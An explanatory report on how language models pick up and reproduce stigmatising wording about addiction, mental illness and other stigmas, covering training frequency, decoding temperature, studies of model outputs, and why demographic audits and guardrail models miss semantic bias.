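# Stigmatising language in language models, and what toxicity filtering costs in coverage

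## What stigmatising language and semantic bias are

Stigmatising language is wording that devalues a person for a condition or attribute, such as an addiction, a mental illness or a disability. Much of it contains no insult. For example, a doctor who writes that a patient is "noncompliant" is using an ordinary clinical word that puts blame for the illness on the patient. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text in huge collections of human writing, and they pick up such wording in the process. Developers often filter those collections for toxic text before training. A filter that looks for slurs and obscenity will usually leave "noncompliant" in place, and it may remove writing by and about the groups it is meant to protect.

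### Stigma and the words that carry it

Many definitions of stigma start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963). Goffman used the word for a "deeply discrediting" attribute that reduces its bearer in other people's minds "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". His examples include physical deformity, race, religion and what he called blemishes of character, which people infer from a record of addiction, mental disorder or unemployment. He added that no attribute discredits by itself, so a stigma is a relation between an attribute and a stereotype. For example, a middle-class boy thinks nothing of walking into a library, but a professional criminal whom Goffman quotes would look over his shoulder before going in.

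Link and Phelan, in *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications*, describe that relation as a process. People label a difference, tie the label to undesirable traits and set "them" apart from "us", and the labelled people then lose status and meet discrimination. All of this depends on power. Psychiatric patients may call a doctor a "pill pusher" and avoid him, but they lack the power to harm him with the name. Grammar also helps separate "them" from "us", since people say that someone "has" cancer or the flu but "is" a schizophrenic. Link and Phelan also recount a 1987 experiment in which readers saw a short description of a person, randomly labelled as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Readers who thought mental patients dangerous tended to reject the person labelled a former mental patient, but that belief made no difference when the label was former back-pain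 patient.

Wording guides try to weaken such links. The US National Institute on Drug Abuse's *Words Matter*, a 2021 handout for clinicians, recommends "person with substance use disorder" instead of "addict", to present the person as having a problem rather than being one. It also recommends "testing negative" instead of "clean" for drug test results.

Other pairs differ only in framing. *Beyond Words*, a 2026 article on teaching medical students about clinical documentation, compares a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain" (10 is the top of the scale patients use to rate their pain). The first version presents the pain as a fact, the second as an account that the reader may doubt. "Insists his pain is 10/10" would invite more doubt. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) groups stigmatising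 wording by whether it marks someone as other ("substance abuser"), assigns blame ("noncompliant") or suggests danger ("combative").

*Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems*, a 2025 review, lists objections to guidance on wording: that it is "word policing", that it distracts from the causes of addiction, and that neutral replacements eventually become pejorative too, an effect known as the euphemism treadmill. The review answers that better wording is one part of a wider reform. Even if neutral terms later become pejorative, "addict" and "person with substance use disorder" can still affect readers differently today. But any fixed list of stigmatising words will become outdated, which matters to a developer who builds a test or a filter on one. Himmelstein and colleagues also concede that there is no agreed list, and the National Institute on Drug Abuse notes that people who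 struggle with drug use commonly use some of these words among themselves.

### How it differs from toxic text

In this report, toxic text means text that a given word list or classifier marks as hateful, abusive, obscene or sexual, so what counts as toxic depends on the tool. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, note that even hate speech has no common definition, so messages given that label in one dataset would not qualify in another. Their definition of abusive language, anything that could "offend, demean, or marginalize another person", is broad enough to cover stigmatising language, while a tool that looks for slurs and threats is too narrow to do so.

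Hospital notes show how little the two overlap. In 48,651 admission notes, Himmelstein and colleagues found "noncompliance" 488 times and "refused" 1,293 times, but never found "junkie". In *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*, Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023) compare such wording most closely to microaggressions, small slights that the speaker may not intend, but note two differences. First, the phrases look ordinary and don't indicate the patient's race or sex. Second, most abuse is better left unsaid, but a clinician has a duty to record that a patient uses drugs or has stopped taking a medicine, and deleting the sentence would remove that information.

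Whether a phrase stigmatises also depends on its context. Harrigian and colleagues had annotators label about 10,000 passages from two collections of notes. Each passage contained a potentially stigmatising phrase. They then tested how well software could reproduce the labels. On the notes from Johns Hopkins, a rule that gave every phrase its most frequent label scored between 0.67 and 0.82 across three tasks, where 1 is perfect. A version of BERT, an early language model, scored between 0.85 and 0.93 after they trained it on the phrases and the surrounding words.

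Formal prose outside the clinic contains the same vocabulary. Eschliman, Kokaze and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance*, searched summaries of research projects funded by the National Institute on Drug Abuse. In 2013, 53.8% of them contained at least one of nine terms that the institute now advises against, and in 2023, 25.5% still did. The most frequent term was "abuse", not counting its appearances in the institute's own name. Specialists wrote these summaries for other specialists, and a toxicity filter would be unlikely to remove them.

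### What such wording does to human readers

Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, in *Do Words Matter?* (2018), tested the effect with a randomised experiment. They gave each of 413 trainee doctors at one urban academic medical centre one of two chart notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. The disease causes attacks of severe pain, which doctors commonly treat with opioids. Both notes contained the same medical information. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) prints some of the paired sentences. The neutral note described him as typically needing opioids for eight to ten pain crises a year, while the stigmatising note read "He is narcotic dependent and in our ED [emergency department] frequently". The neutral note's "He is in obvious distress" became "He appears to be in distress". The stigmatising note also included that he had been outside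 a McDonald's before the attack and that his girlfriend was on the hospital bed with her shoes on.

On an attitude scale from 7 to 35, readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.6 and readers of the neutral one 25.6. The residents, who had finished medical school and were training in a specialty, also chose how to treat the patient's pain. Their choices were given a combined intensity score from 2 to 7, which averaged 5.56 after the stigmatising note and 6.22 after the neutral one. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, even trainees who recognised the language as stigmatising were more likely to think worse of the patient and to treat his pain less aggressively.

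Readers were assigned their note at random, so the difference between the notes caused the difference in the answers. It is unknown which phrase was responsible, because the notes differed in many places and some of the changes added detail instead of rewording it. The patient was hypothetical and treatment was chosen from multiple-choice answers, so the size of the effect may be different with real patients.

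Evidence on single terms supports the same conclusion. Himmelstein and colleagues cite vignette experiments in which clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for people described as "substance abusers" than for people described as having a substance use disorder. *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 655 emergency physicians in which those who said "sickler" tended to hold more negative attitudes towards patients with sickle cell disease. This is a correlation, and the word may reflect the attitude more than cause it.

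The measured frequency of stigmatising wording depends heavily on what one counts. Himmelstein and colleagues searched the 2018 admission notes of a single academic medical centre for terms that published guidelines and studies call stigmatising. They found them in 2.5% of all notes and in 6.9% of notes on patients with diabetes. The rate was 0.67 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.18) in notes on Black patients than in notes on White patients, a relative increase of 26.8%. Differences between individual clinicians explained almost none of the variation, so a few prejudiced writers did not account for the pattern.

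Broader definitions give far higher figures. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (2024) counted any language that cast doubt on the patient's history and found it in 71.0% of 54,936 admission notes, again more often for Black patients. Negative language is also more common when a patient carries several stigmas. In April 2026, HealthDay's *AI reveals negative labels in medical records for sickle cell patients* reported negative descriptors in 7% of notes on Black patients, but in 19% of notes on Black patients who had all three of sickle cell disease, chronic pain and opioid use disorder.

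### Representational and allocative harm

The trainees in the experiment by Goddu and colleagues thought less of the patient and prescribed him less pain relief. Research on bias in language technology has separate names for these harms. Under the definitions adopted in *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a representational harm arises when a system represents a social group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. An allocative (or allocational) harm arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs.

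Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that 30 gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it. Blodgett and colleagues also object to treating demeaning portrayals as important only for their imagined later effects, and argue that such portrayals are harmful in their own right.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds quality-of-service harm, in which a system works less well for some groups of users. For instance, speakers of non-standard dialects get poorer results on tasks from translation to question answering. This harm is the main concern when a filter removes a group's writing from the training data.

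### Semantic bias

In this report, semantic bias means bias carried by the associations and framing of words. A model shows it if it recommends weaker pain relief after reading "drug seeking", whoever the patient is. This differs from bias triggered by a stated demographic group, which testers usually check for with a demographic audit. They change a person's stated race, gender, age or similar and look for a change in the model's output. Both kinds of bias can occur in the same hospital. Harrigian and colleagues found that BERT's representation of a potentially stigmatising phrase revealed little about the patient's race or sex beyond what the phrase's frequency already revealed. Black patients may be described as "noncompliant" more often, but the word means much the same thing in everyone's notes.

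Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, use the term more narrowly. For them, semantic bias sits in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language system represents the meanings of words. If the training text mentions male doctors more often than female ones, the embedding for "doctor" ends up closer to "he" than to "she". They count this as one of four origins of bias:

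- **Selection bias:** the people who wrote the training text differ from the people on whom the system is used. Grammar software that learned from *Wall Street Journal* articles is most accurate on the language of middle-aged white men.
- **Label bias:** the human labels in the data are wrong in a way that depends on the group. Annotators looking for hate speech make more mistakes on posts by Black authors.
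- **Overamplification:** the model exaggerates a real difference. In one set of image captions, 58% of those that placed a person in a kitchen mentioned women, and models trained on the set predicted women 63% of the time.
- **Semantic bias:** the associations between words are themselves skewed, whoever wrote the text.

Any of these can produce two measurable results, outcome disparity and error disparity. Here A is a human attribute such as age, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the model's prediction. An outcome disparity exists when the distribution of Ŷ for a given A differs from an ideal distribution of Y for that A. Choosing the ideal is partly a moral decision, since the current share of women among computer scientists, for example, may not be the right target. An error disparity exists when the error |Y − Ŷ| is systematically larger for some values of A than for others. Measuring it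 requires true answers to compare with the predictions, but no ideal distribution.

### Training, filtering and perplexity

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a huge corpus, much of it from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of texts, such as clinical notes, and shifts the model towards their vocabulary and style.

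A pretraining filter is a rule or model that selects which text to remove before pretraining. The simplest is a blocklist, which removes any sentence or page that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier scores each text, and the developer discards whatever scores above a chosen threshold. A quality filter keeps text that resembles a reference collection such as Wikipedia. Guardrail models label prompts or outputs safe or unsafe while a system is in use. Detoxification is any method meant to make a model produce less toxic text, whether it changes the data, the training or decoding, the step that picks each output token.

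Every removal can reduce coverage, that is, how well the training data, and so the model, represent the topics, people and dialects found in real text. One way to look for the damage is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each one. The expression inside the brackets is the average prediction loss. A model that gave every token a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely options each time, so lower is better.

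A subgroup performance gap is a difference in a model's error or prediction quality between text by or about different groups. A tester might compare perplexity on news prose with perplexity on African American English (AAE), a family of dialects that many Black Americans speak, with its own consistent grammar and vocabulary. Some texts are harder for any model to predict, so a gap alone does not prove that a filter caused it. Comparing two models that differ only in how their training data was filtered gives better evidence of the filter's effect.

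## How a model comes to produce stigmatising language

A language model writes by repeating the prediction step from its training. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Whether the model writes "addict" or "person with substance use disorder" depends on how often each term appeared in the training text, which other words the model associates with each term, what the user has already written, and how the software picks each token.

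### Frequency in the training text

Take an invented sentence, "The clinic admitted the ___ at midnight". Suppose that in the training text "addict" fills this slot 90% of the time and "person with substance use disorder" fills it the other 10%. For simplicity, treat the longer phrase as a single option. If the model gives "addict" a probability of q, its average prediction loss at the slot is

loss = −0.9 × log q − 0.1 × log(1 − q),

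which is lowest when q = 0.9. The loss there is 0.33 (with natural logarithms), while a model that gave both forms an even chance would have a loss of 0.69. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to copy the proportions in its text, and a model with more neutral habits than its sources predicts them worse.

Those proportions vary with context. If medical journals mostly use the neutral phrase and crime reports mostly use "addict", a model trained on both will favour the neutral phrase after text from a medical journal and "addict" after a crime report.

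Official terminology also changes faster than the text models are trained on. The US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism now prefers "alcohol use disorder" to "alcohol abuse", "alcohol dependence" and "alcoholism", according to Harvard Gazette's *Alcohol is dangerous so is alcoholic* (2024). But a web crawl collects old pages along with new ones. If a corpus held equal amounts of text from each of the last 20 years, and every writer had switched to the new term five years ago, the old term would still account for three-quarters of the uses.

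Many writers still use the older terms. A team led by Wei Zhang, a liver specialist at Massachusetts General Hospital, reviewed the websites of more than 100 US liver transplant centres and the addiction psychiatry pages of the same institutions. HCPLive (2024) reported that 88% of the transplant sites and 46% of the psychiatry sites contained stigmatising terms. Roughly 80% of the transplant sites used only stigmatising terms for alcohol use disorder, compared with 31% of the psychiatry sites, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The institutes that issue the guidance also have older terms in their names, so each mention of the National Institute on Drug Abuse adds the word "abuse" to the corpus.

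Clinicians can also repeat a stigmatising term by copying it forward from one note to the next, as *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out. One doctor's "drug addict" may then appear many times in the record, and each copy would reinforce the term as normal usage in a model trained on that record. Such terms are especially likely in the notes of patients with addictions. Center for Health Care Strategies' *The incidence and disparities in use of stigmatizing language in clinical notes* describes an analysis of over 500,000 notes from one year at a health system in Massachusetts and New Hampshire, in which patients with substance use disorder were likely to have at least one note with stigmatising language.

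### Association between words

A model writes "addict" rather than a neutral phrase because "addict" is more common in its training text. It also learns which words tend to occur together, and the words it writes around "addict" depend on these associations.

Researchers first measured this in embeddings, using a method adapted from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and images to two sides of a screen as fast as they can. Lai (2026), in *When AI Hesitates*, writes that in the race version people are much slower when White faces or names share a side with "Bad" and Black ones with "Good" than when the pairing is reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people associate the categories.

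Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, replaced reaction time with the angle between embeddings. They called the result the Word Embedding Association Test. It takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. For a single word w, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B).

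Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is higher for words that occur in similar company. A positive score means that w sits closer to A than to B. The size of the bias is

effect size = [(mean of s over X) − (mean of s over Y)] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Caliskan and colleagues tested ready-made word embeddings built from 840 billion tokens of web text. They compared how closely 32 European American and 32 African American first names were associated with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The European American names were more strongly associated with the pleasant words, relative to the unpleasant ones, by an average of 1.41 standard deviations. Randomly dividing the names into two groups would produce a difference this large about once in 100 million tries. Nobody had labelled any name as good or bad, so the association came from ordinary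 text.

The same embeddings also held accurate information. The closeness of an occupation's name to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. A developer therefore can't remove the prejudice by removing all associations, because a model's knowledge of the world is also stored as associations.

The test has two limits when applied to stigmatising language. The embeddings that Caliskan and colleagues used have no entries for phrases of several words, so the test cannot compare "addict" with "person with substance use disorder". They also give each word a single position regardless of meaning, so "clean" is represented the same way whether it describes a drug test result or a kitchen. Current language models represent each word according to its context, which removes both limits but makes association harder to measure.

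Later researchers therefore tested models on whole sentences. Mina, Falcão and Gonzalez-Agirre (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Intrinsic Stigma in Masked Language Models*, gave statements from a psychological questionnaire on stigma to two models that predict a hidden word, and found that both treated mental and physical illness significantly differently. Lai and his colleagues gave a version of the Implicit Association Test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models took more steps over pairings that defy common stereotypes than over those that confirm them. Across 36,000 invented clinical cases, Docking, Li and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still reproduced stereotypes about the race and gender of people with particular diseases,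 despite their intermediate steps.

### Repetition of the user's wording

The probability of each token depends on all the earlier ones, including those in the user's question. If someone writes "My brother is an alcoholic, how do I talk to him?", then "alcoholic" is already in the text the model is continuing. Writers usually keep to one term for one thing, so the model has learned to give that word a higher probability. In the invented example, the share of "addict" might rise from 90% to 97% after a question that contains it. Through the same tendency, stigmatising wording in a patient's notes can also sway the advice a model gives.

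Evidence that models repeat a user's stigmatising words comes mostly from comparing answers to different questions. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* (de Vries and Schaub, 2026) reviews a study by Wang and colleagues that asked 14 models about alcohol and drugs. Labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic" appeared particularly often in answers when the user's question contained them. Questions with such words may also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than one that asks the same question in two wordings.

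Repetition of the user's wording cannot fully explain why models produce stigmatising language. De Vries and Schaub cite work by Hackl, who found that models often use person-first language for depression and anxiety but do so far less reliably for addiction, where they sometimes introduce non-inclusive terms that the user had not written.

### Decoding

One common decoding setting, temperature, controls how far the software favours the likeliest option. At temperature T, an option with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

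pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares both probabilities in the invented example, 0.9 and 0.1, to get 0.81 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives "addict" 98.8% and the neutral phrase 1.2%.

| Setting | "Addict" | Neutral phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 96% | 4% |
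| Temperature 0.5 | 99% | 1% |
| Always the likeliest option | 100% | 0% |

One writer in ten in the invented corpus used the neutral phrase, but a model that always picks the most likely option would never use it. Lowering the temperature increases the share of whichever phrase is more common. If 60% of the training text used the neutral phrase, a temperature of 0.5 would raise its share to 69%. A low temperature is therefore a problem mainly for topics where the older vocabulary is still more common.

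Settings in this range are common. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a temperature of 0.7, while the provider of a third model, Kimi K2.6, fixed its temperature at 1.0. Real decoding is also more complicated than the example, because the software chooses tokens, not whole phrases. After "He is an", the model can hardly continue with "person", so choosing "an" largely rules out the neutral phrase.

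Models also choose words by random sampling, so the same question can produce "addict" one time and a neutral phrase the next. Kennedy, who writes on addiction terms in clinical documentation, gives this randomness as one reason clinicians need to keep reviewing what models write. Auditors need to run each question several times, because one clean answer is weak evidence.

### Fourteen models on alcohol and drugs

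In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues tested 14 large language models for stigmatising language by asking them 60 questions of the kind that patients ask. Walter (2025) reports in *Unmasking AI Bias* that there were 20 questions each on alcohol use disorder, alcohol-associated liver disease and substance use disorder, and that the model versions dated from mid-September 2024. Two physicians checked every answer against the terminology guidance of the two national institutes, and a third settled disagreements.

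Models given no special instruction used stigmatising language in 35.4% of their answers, according to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*. All 14 models produced some, at different rates. The most common terms were "alcohol abuse" and "substance abuse", labels such as "addict" and "alcoholic", the disease name "alcoholic cirrhosis", and "clean" or "dirty" for test results. Most of these are outdated clinical terms rather than insults.

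Models were more than twice as likely to use stigmatising language when asked about liver disease as when asked about alcohol use disorder. This fits Zhang's survey of websites, where liver transplant centres used the older terms far more than psychiatrists did, and it supports the idea that models repeat the terms used in each specialty's texts. But the older names of the liver diseases contain "alcoholic", so these questions also gave the models more occasions to use the word.

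Longer answers were more likely to contain a stigmatising term, which Walter attributes to their having more opportunities to use one. Walter puts the rate at about 2.5 terms per 1,000 words. If terms occurred independently at that rate, 22% of 100-word answers and 63% of 400-word answers would contain at least one. A model can therefore look worse than another just because it writes more, so a fair comparison should include terms per 1,000 words as well as the share of answers affected.

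Wang and colleagues then added instructions that listed terms to avoid and terms to prefer. The share of answers with stigmatising language fell by 82%, to 6.3%, and every model improved. Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, but that figure matches the fall in the odds (the number of answers with such language divided by the number without), not the fall in the share.

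Because the models and questions stayed the same, the instruction is the most plausible cause of the fall in stigmatising language. A model's output depends on the earlier text, so the instruction made neutral phrases more likely, just as a user's "alcoholic" makes the model more likely to repeat that word. The models evidently already had the neutral vocabulary but did not use it by default. The physicians were checking terminology, so the result is weak evidence about framing.

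The models that Wang and colleagues tested are now more than two years old. In July 2026 Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a separate group of researchers in China, asked three newer models 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections, twice each. Their standing instruction to the models was to provide accurate, comprehensive and safe information, and it did not mention stigma. Two skin and sexual-health specialists, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated how respectful the language was from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 scored significantly higher than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 was among the most accurate. The rating scale was new and unvalidated, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that accuracy and respectful wording do not automatically improve together.

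### Reasoning over real clinical notes

All of these questions were short and invented. In a preprint of August 2026, Yang, Gu and colleagues tested 107 models on 35 tasks that used real clinical data, which gave 3,745 pairs of model and task. They searched the models' reasoning for judgmental or stereotyping terms, using software that psychiatrists had validated. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026) reports that 84.06% of the pairs contained such terms, though usually at a low rate. The rate within a pair ranged from 0% to 33.33%, and the averages for different kinds of model were around 2%.

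Reasoning models had a higher rate than other models (2.35% against 1.70%). One possible reason is that they write more intermediate text, which gives more opportunities for stigmatising language, as in the study by Wang and colleagues. Another is that they continue from their own earlier steps, so writing "noncompliant" in an early step makes the word more likely in later steps and in the final answer. Openly available models had a slightly higher rate than proprietary ones (1.97% against 1.60%). Models specialised for medicine did not differ significantly from general ones.

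In 19.76% of the pairs, the model's reasoning contained more stigmatising language than the patient notes it was given. Copying cannot explain the excess, so the models added wording of their own. In the other four-fifths, the reasoning contained no more than the notes did, which is compatible with copying. Some copying may also be harmless, since a model can repeat the same words to challenge a note or to endorse it.

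Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.304 between stigma rates and accuracy. This does not show that biased language directly lowers accuracy, although Yesil Science interprets it that way. Weaker models may both make more mistakes and copy more carelessly, and difficult tasks may involve notes with more stigmatising language. The prompting result is better evidence, because targeted instructions cut stigma rates by up to 91.91% without lowering clinical performance. The models therefore did not need the stigmatising wording to do the tasks. The 91.91% figure is the best case, and the typical reduction may be smaller.

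A model's reasoning can also reveal attitudes that don't appear in its final answer. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), at the online therapy company BetterHelp, argue that standard multiple-choice tests of mental-health stigma miss biases in a model's underlying logic. They used clinicians' expertise to sort the stigmatising language in the intermediate steps into common patterns. A model may treat the person as dangerous in its reasoning but still choose the acceptable option, and a test that records only the option would score it as correct.

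### From training text to output

Experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues show that instructions alter a model's wording. Neither group changed any model's training text, so the claim that frequent stigmatising terms in that text cause stigmatising answers is an inference. Kennedy makes the same inference about health records, reasoning that models generate output from earlier text, which may include stigmatising language.

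It is a strong inference, because pretraining directly rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text. But developers then train chatbots further by rewarding preferred answers, which can shift the proportions in their output a long way in either direction. We cannot tell from outputs alone whether the contrast Hackl found between depression and addiction reflects the source text or developers paying more attention to one topic than to the other.

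A direct test would be to train two models on the same corpus, with "addict" replaced by a neutral phrase in one copy, and compare what the models write. Removing the pages that contain the word would also remove everything else on them and so reduce coverage. For older word embeddings, *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing bias to its sources in the training text. Tracing is much harder for a large language model because training one takes far more text and computation.

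The decoding step needs no new training, and its arithmetic is certain, but its practical effect depends on how uneven a model's probabilities are. Anyone with access to those probabilities can check this by recording them for "addict" and its alternatives in a few hundred sentences, then generating the same sentences at several temperatures and counting how often each word appears.

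## Why demographic audits miss stigma

A demographic audit can expose discrimination, but a model can pass one and still have a strong semantic bias. Most audits make four choices that can each hide stigma: they cover only a few groups, keep the wording of the case the same, name the group to a model trained to be careful about it, and average the results over many conditions.

### How a demographic audit works

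The auditor writes a case, such as a patient with a broken leg, and makes copies that differ only in the group label. The model answers every copy, and the auditor compares the answers. Let y(x, g, w) be the model's output, for example the probability that it recommends an opioid, for a patient with clinical facts x and group label g, described in wording w. The audit estimates

D = average over cases of [ y(x, g₁, w) − y(x, g₀, w) ],

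where g₀ is a reference group and g₁ is the group under test. Only g changes, so if D differs from zero by more than chance allows, the label caused the difference.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied this procedure to pain management, where human doctors undertreat patients from racial minorities. Each case appeared under eight identities (four races and two sexes), with the White man as the reference. One version stated the patient's race and sex, while another gave only a name, such as Greg. Both copies in a comparison used the same sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices in decoding, which reduces differences due to chance.

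An audit with many comparisons will turn up some apparent differences by chance. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies, which covered 17 models. At the usual 5% threshold, an unbiased set of models would produce about 69 false alarms. No difference remained after correction for the number of comparisons.

Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues, who reran identical prompts on six models and found that the answers differed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated pairs. This rate is called the noise floor. If swapping a patient's race changes 10% of a model's answers, and rerunning the prompt also changes 10%, the audit has found no evidence that race affected the answers.

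The audit by Young and Matthews gives fairly strong evidence about pain ratings, where every difference between groups was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker because their first study could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

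Other audits do find differences. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that models sometimes recommended different treatments for clinically identical cases when the patient's social and demographic background changed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). In an earlier study of emergency triage (deciding which patients need care first), Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five proprietary models. The lower figure is within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured on other models, but the higher one is well above that range.

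### Stigmas outside the protected categories

An audit can only detect bias against the groups whose labels it swaps, and auditors usually swap race, gender and age. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit that also varied patients' circumstances and histories. Psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not. An audit that tested only race would have missed these harmful changes.

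Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, tested a much longer list of groups. US law protects some of these groups from discrimination but not many others, such as poor people, who are not a protected class under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. Psychologists had already asked Americans to rate each stigma on six features: aesthetics (how much disgust it evokes), concealability (how visible it is to others), course (how long it lasts), disruptiveness (how much it interferes with social interaction), origin (whether people think it was present at birth, accidental or deliberate) and peril (how threatening or contagious people think it is).

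The 93 stigmas fall into five clusters based on their ratings. People see stigmas in the "threatening" cluster, such as having a criminal record, as dangerous and as the person's own doing. Those in the "sociodemographic" cluster, such as old age, are visible and lasting, but people don't consider them dangerous or blame anyone for them. The other three clusters are "awkward" (autism, for example), "innocuous persistent" (being Jewish) and "unappealing persistent" (obesity).

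Gueorguieva and Caliskan used SocialStigmaQA, a benchmark of 37 everyday scenarios. In one, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient who has a given stigma. Each scenario has three versions for each of 93 stigmas: a plain one, one in which the person asking expresses doubt, and one in which they express a positive intention, such as wanting to treat as many patients as possible. Each scenario also has one version that mentions no stigma, for a total of 37 × 3 × 93 + 37 = 10,360 prompts. The benchmark specifies which answer to each prompt, "yes" or "no", counts as biased. The researchers tested Granite 3.0-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small models now about two years old.

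Together, the three models gave the biased answer to 60% of prompts about the threatening cluster and 11% of prompts about the sociodemographic one. Across all 93 stigmas, those that people saw as more perilous received more biased answers (a correlation of 0.65). So did stigmas that people regard as temporary and those that the models themselves rated as visible, but the visibility result is hard to interpret because the models' visibility ratings were inaccurate. On a scale from 0 (easy to hide) to 6 (impossible to hide), people rated a previous abortion 0.11, while Granite rated it 4.52.

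The 60% figure depends on how the benchmark scores caution. It counts advising an employer not to hire a gang member as biased, although many people would consider that advice sensible. Giving the same advice about a candidate with HIV is discrimination in almost any job. Gueorguieva and Caliskan give both gang membership and HIV as examples of highly perilous stigmas, so the 60% rate for such stigmas mixes prejudice with defensible caution. Caution is rarely defensible when the attribute is old age or being Asian American, which accounts for some of the gap between 60% and 11%.

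The scoring can also hide bias. Gueorguieva and Caliskan removed the benchmark's "can't tell" option and counted any answer other than a clear yes or no as unbiased. A model that avoided the question while casting doubt on the person would be scored as unbiased. It would be better to first ask people whether the stigma is relevant to each scenario, then count negative answers as biased only where it is not.

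Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggest that the sociodemographic rate may be low because developers have worked to reduce bias against protected groups. If so, demographic audits test for the biases that developers have already done the most to reduce.

### Guardrail models

Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran all 10,360 prompts through the guardrail model offered by each model's developer, without generating new answers. They counted a biased answer as prevented if the guardrail flagged the prompt that had led to it. They report the reductions as 10.4%, 1.4% and 7.8%, but these are percentage points. The last column of the table gives each reduction as a share of the original rate.

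| Guardrail | Prompts flagged | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 31.9% | 24.6% | 14.2% | 42% |
| Mistral Moderation | 23.5% | 32.9% | 25.1% | 24% |
| Llama Guard | 7.6% | 33.5% | 32.1% | 4% |

If a guardrail flagged prompts at random, the share of biased answers it prevented would equal the share of prompts it flagged. Mistral's guardrail performed almost exactly at this level, Llama Guard did worse, and only Granite Guardian did better.

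The guardrails also rarely flagged prompts for bias. Llama Guard put 44 of the 10,360 prompts in its "Hate" category, and Mistral's guardrail put 632 under "Hate and Discrimination". Granite Guardian's separate setting for social bias flagged 0.76% of the prompts and barely changed the rate of biased answers. Llama Guard flagged the stigma "having sex for money" as a sex crime, which suggests that it was reacting to keywords.

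Gueorguieva and Caliskan treat the low counts as a failure to recognise biased intent. But a doctor who asks whether to accept a patient with HIV has not expressed hatred, and may want to hear that refusing would be wrong. The harm would be in the model's answer, which a prompt-only guardrail does not check. Blocking the question would also leave the doctor without a fair answer.

### The wording stays the same

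The audit can isolate the label's effect because it keeps everything else constant, including the wording. Suppose a model recommends strong pain relief for 80% of patients with neutral notes but only 50% of patients whose notes say "drug-seeking", whatever their race. An audit compares 80% with 80% if it uses neutral notes, and 50% with 50% if it uses stigmatising ones. D is zero in both cases, even though the model recommends strong pain relief for 30 fewer patients in every 100 when the notes contain the phrase.

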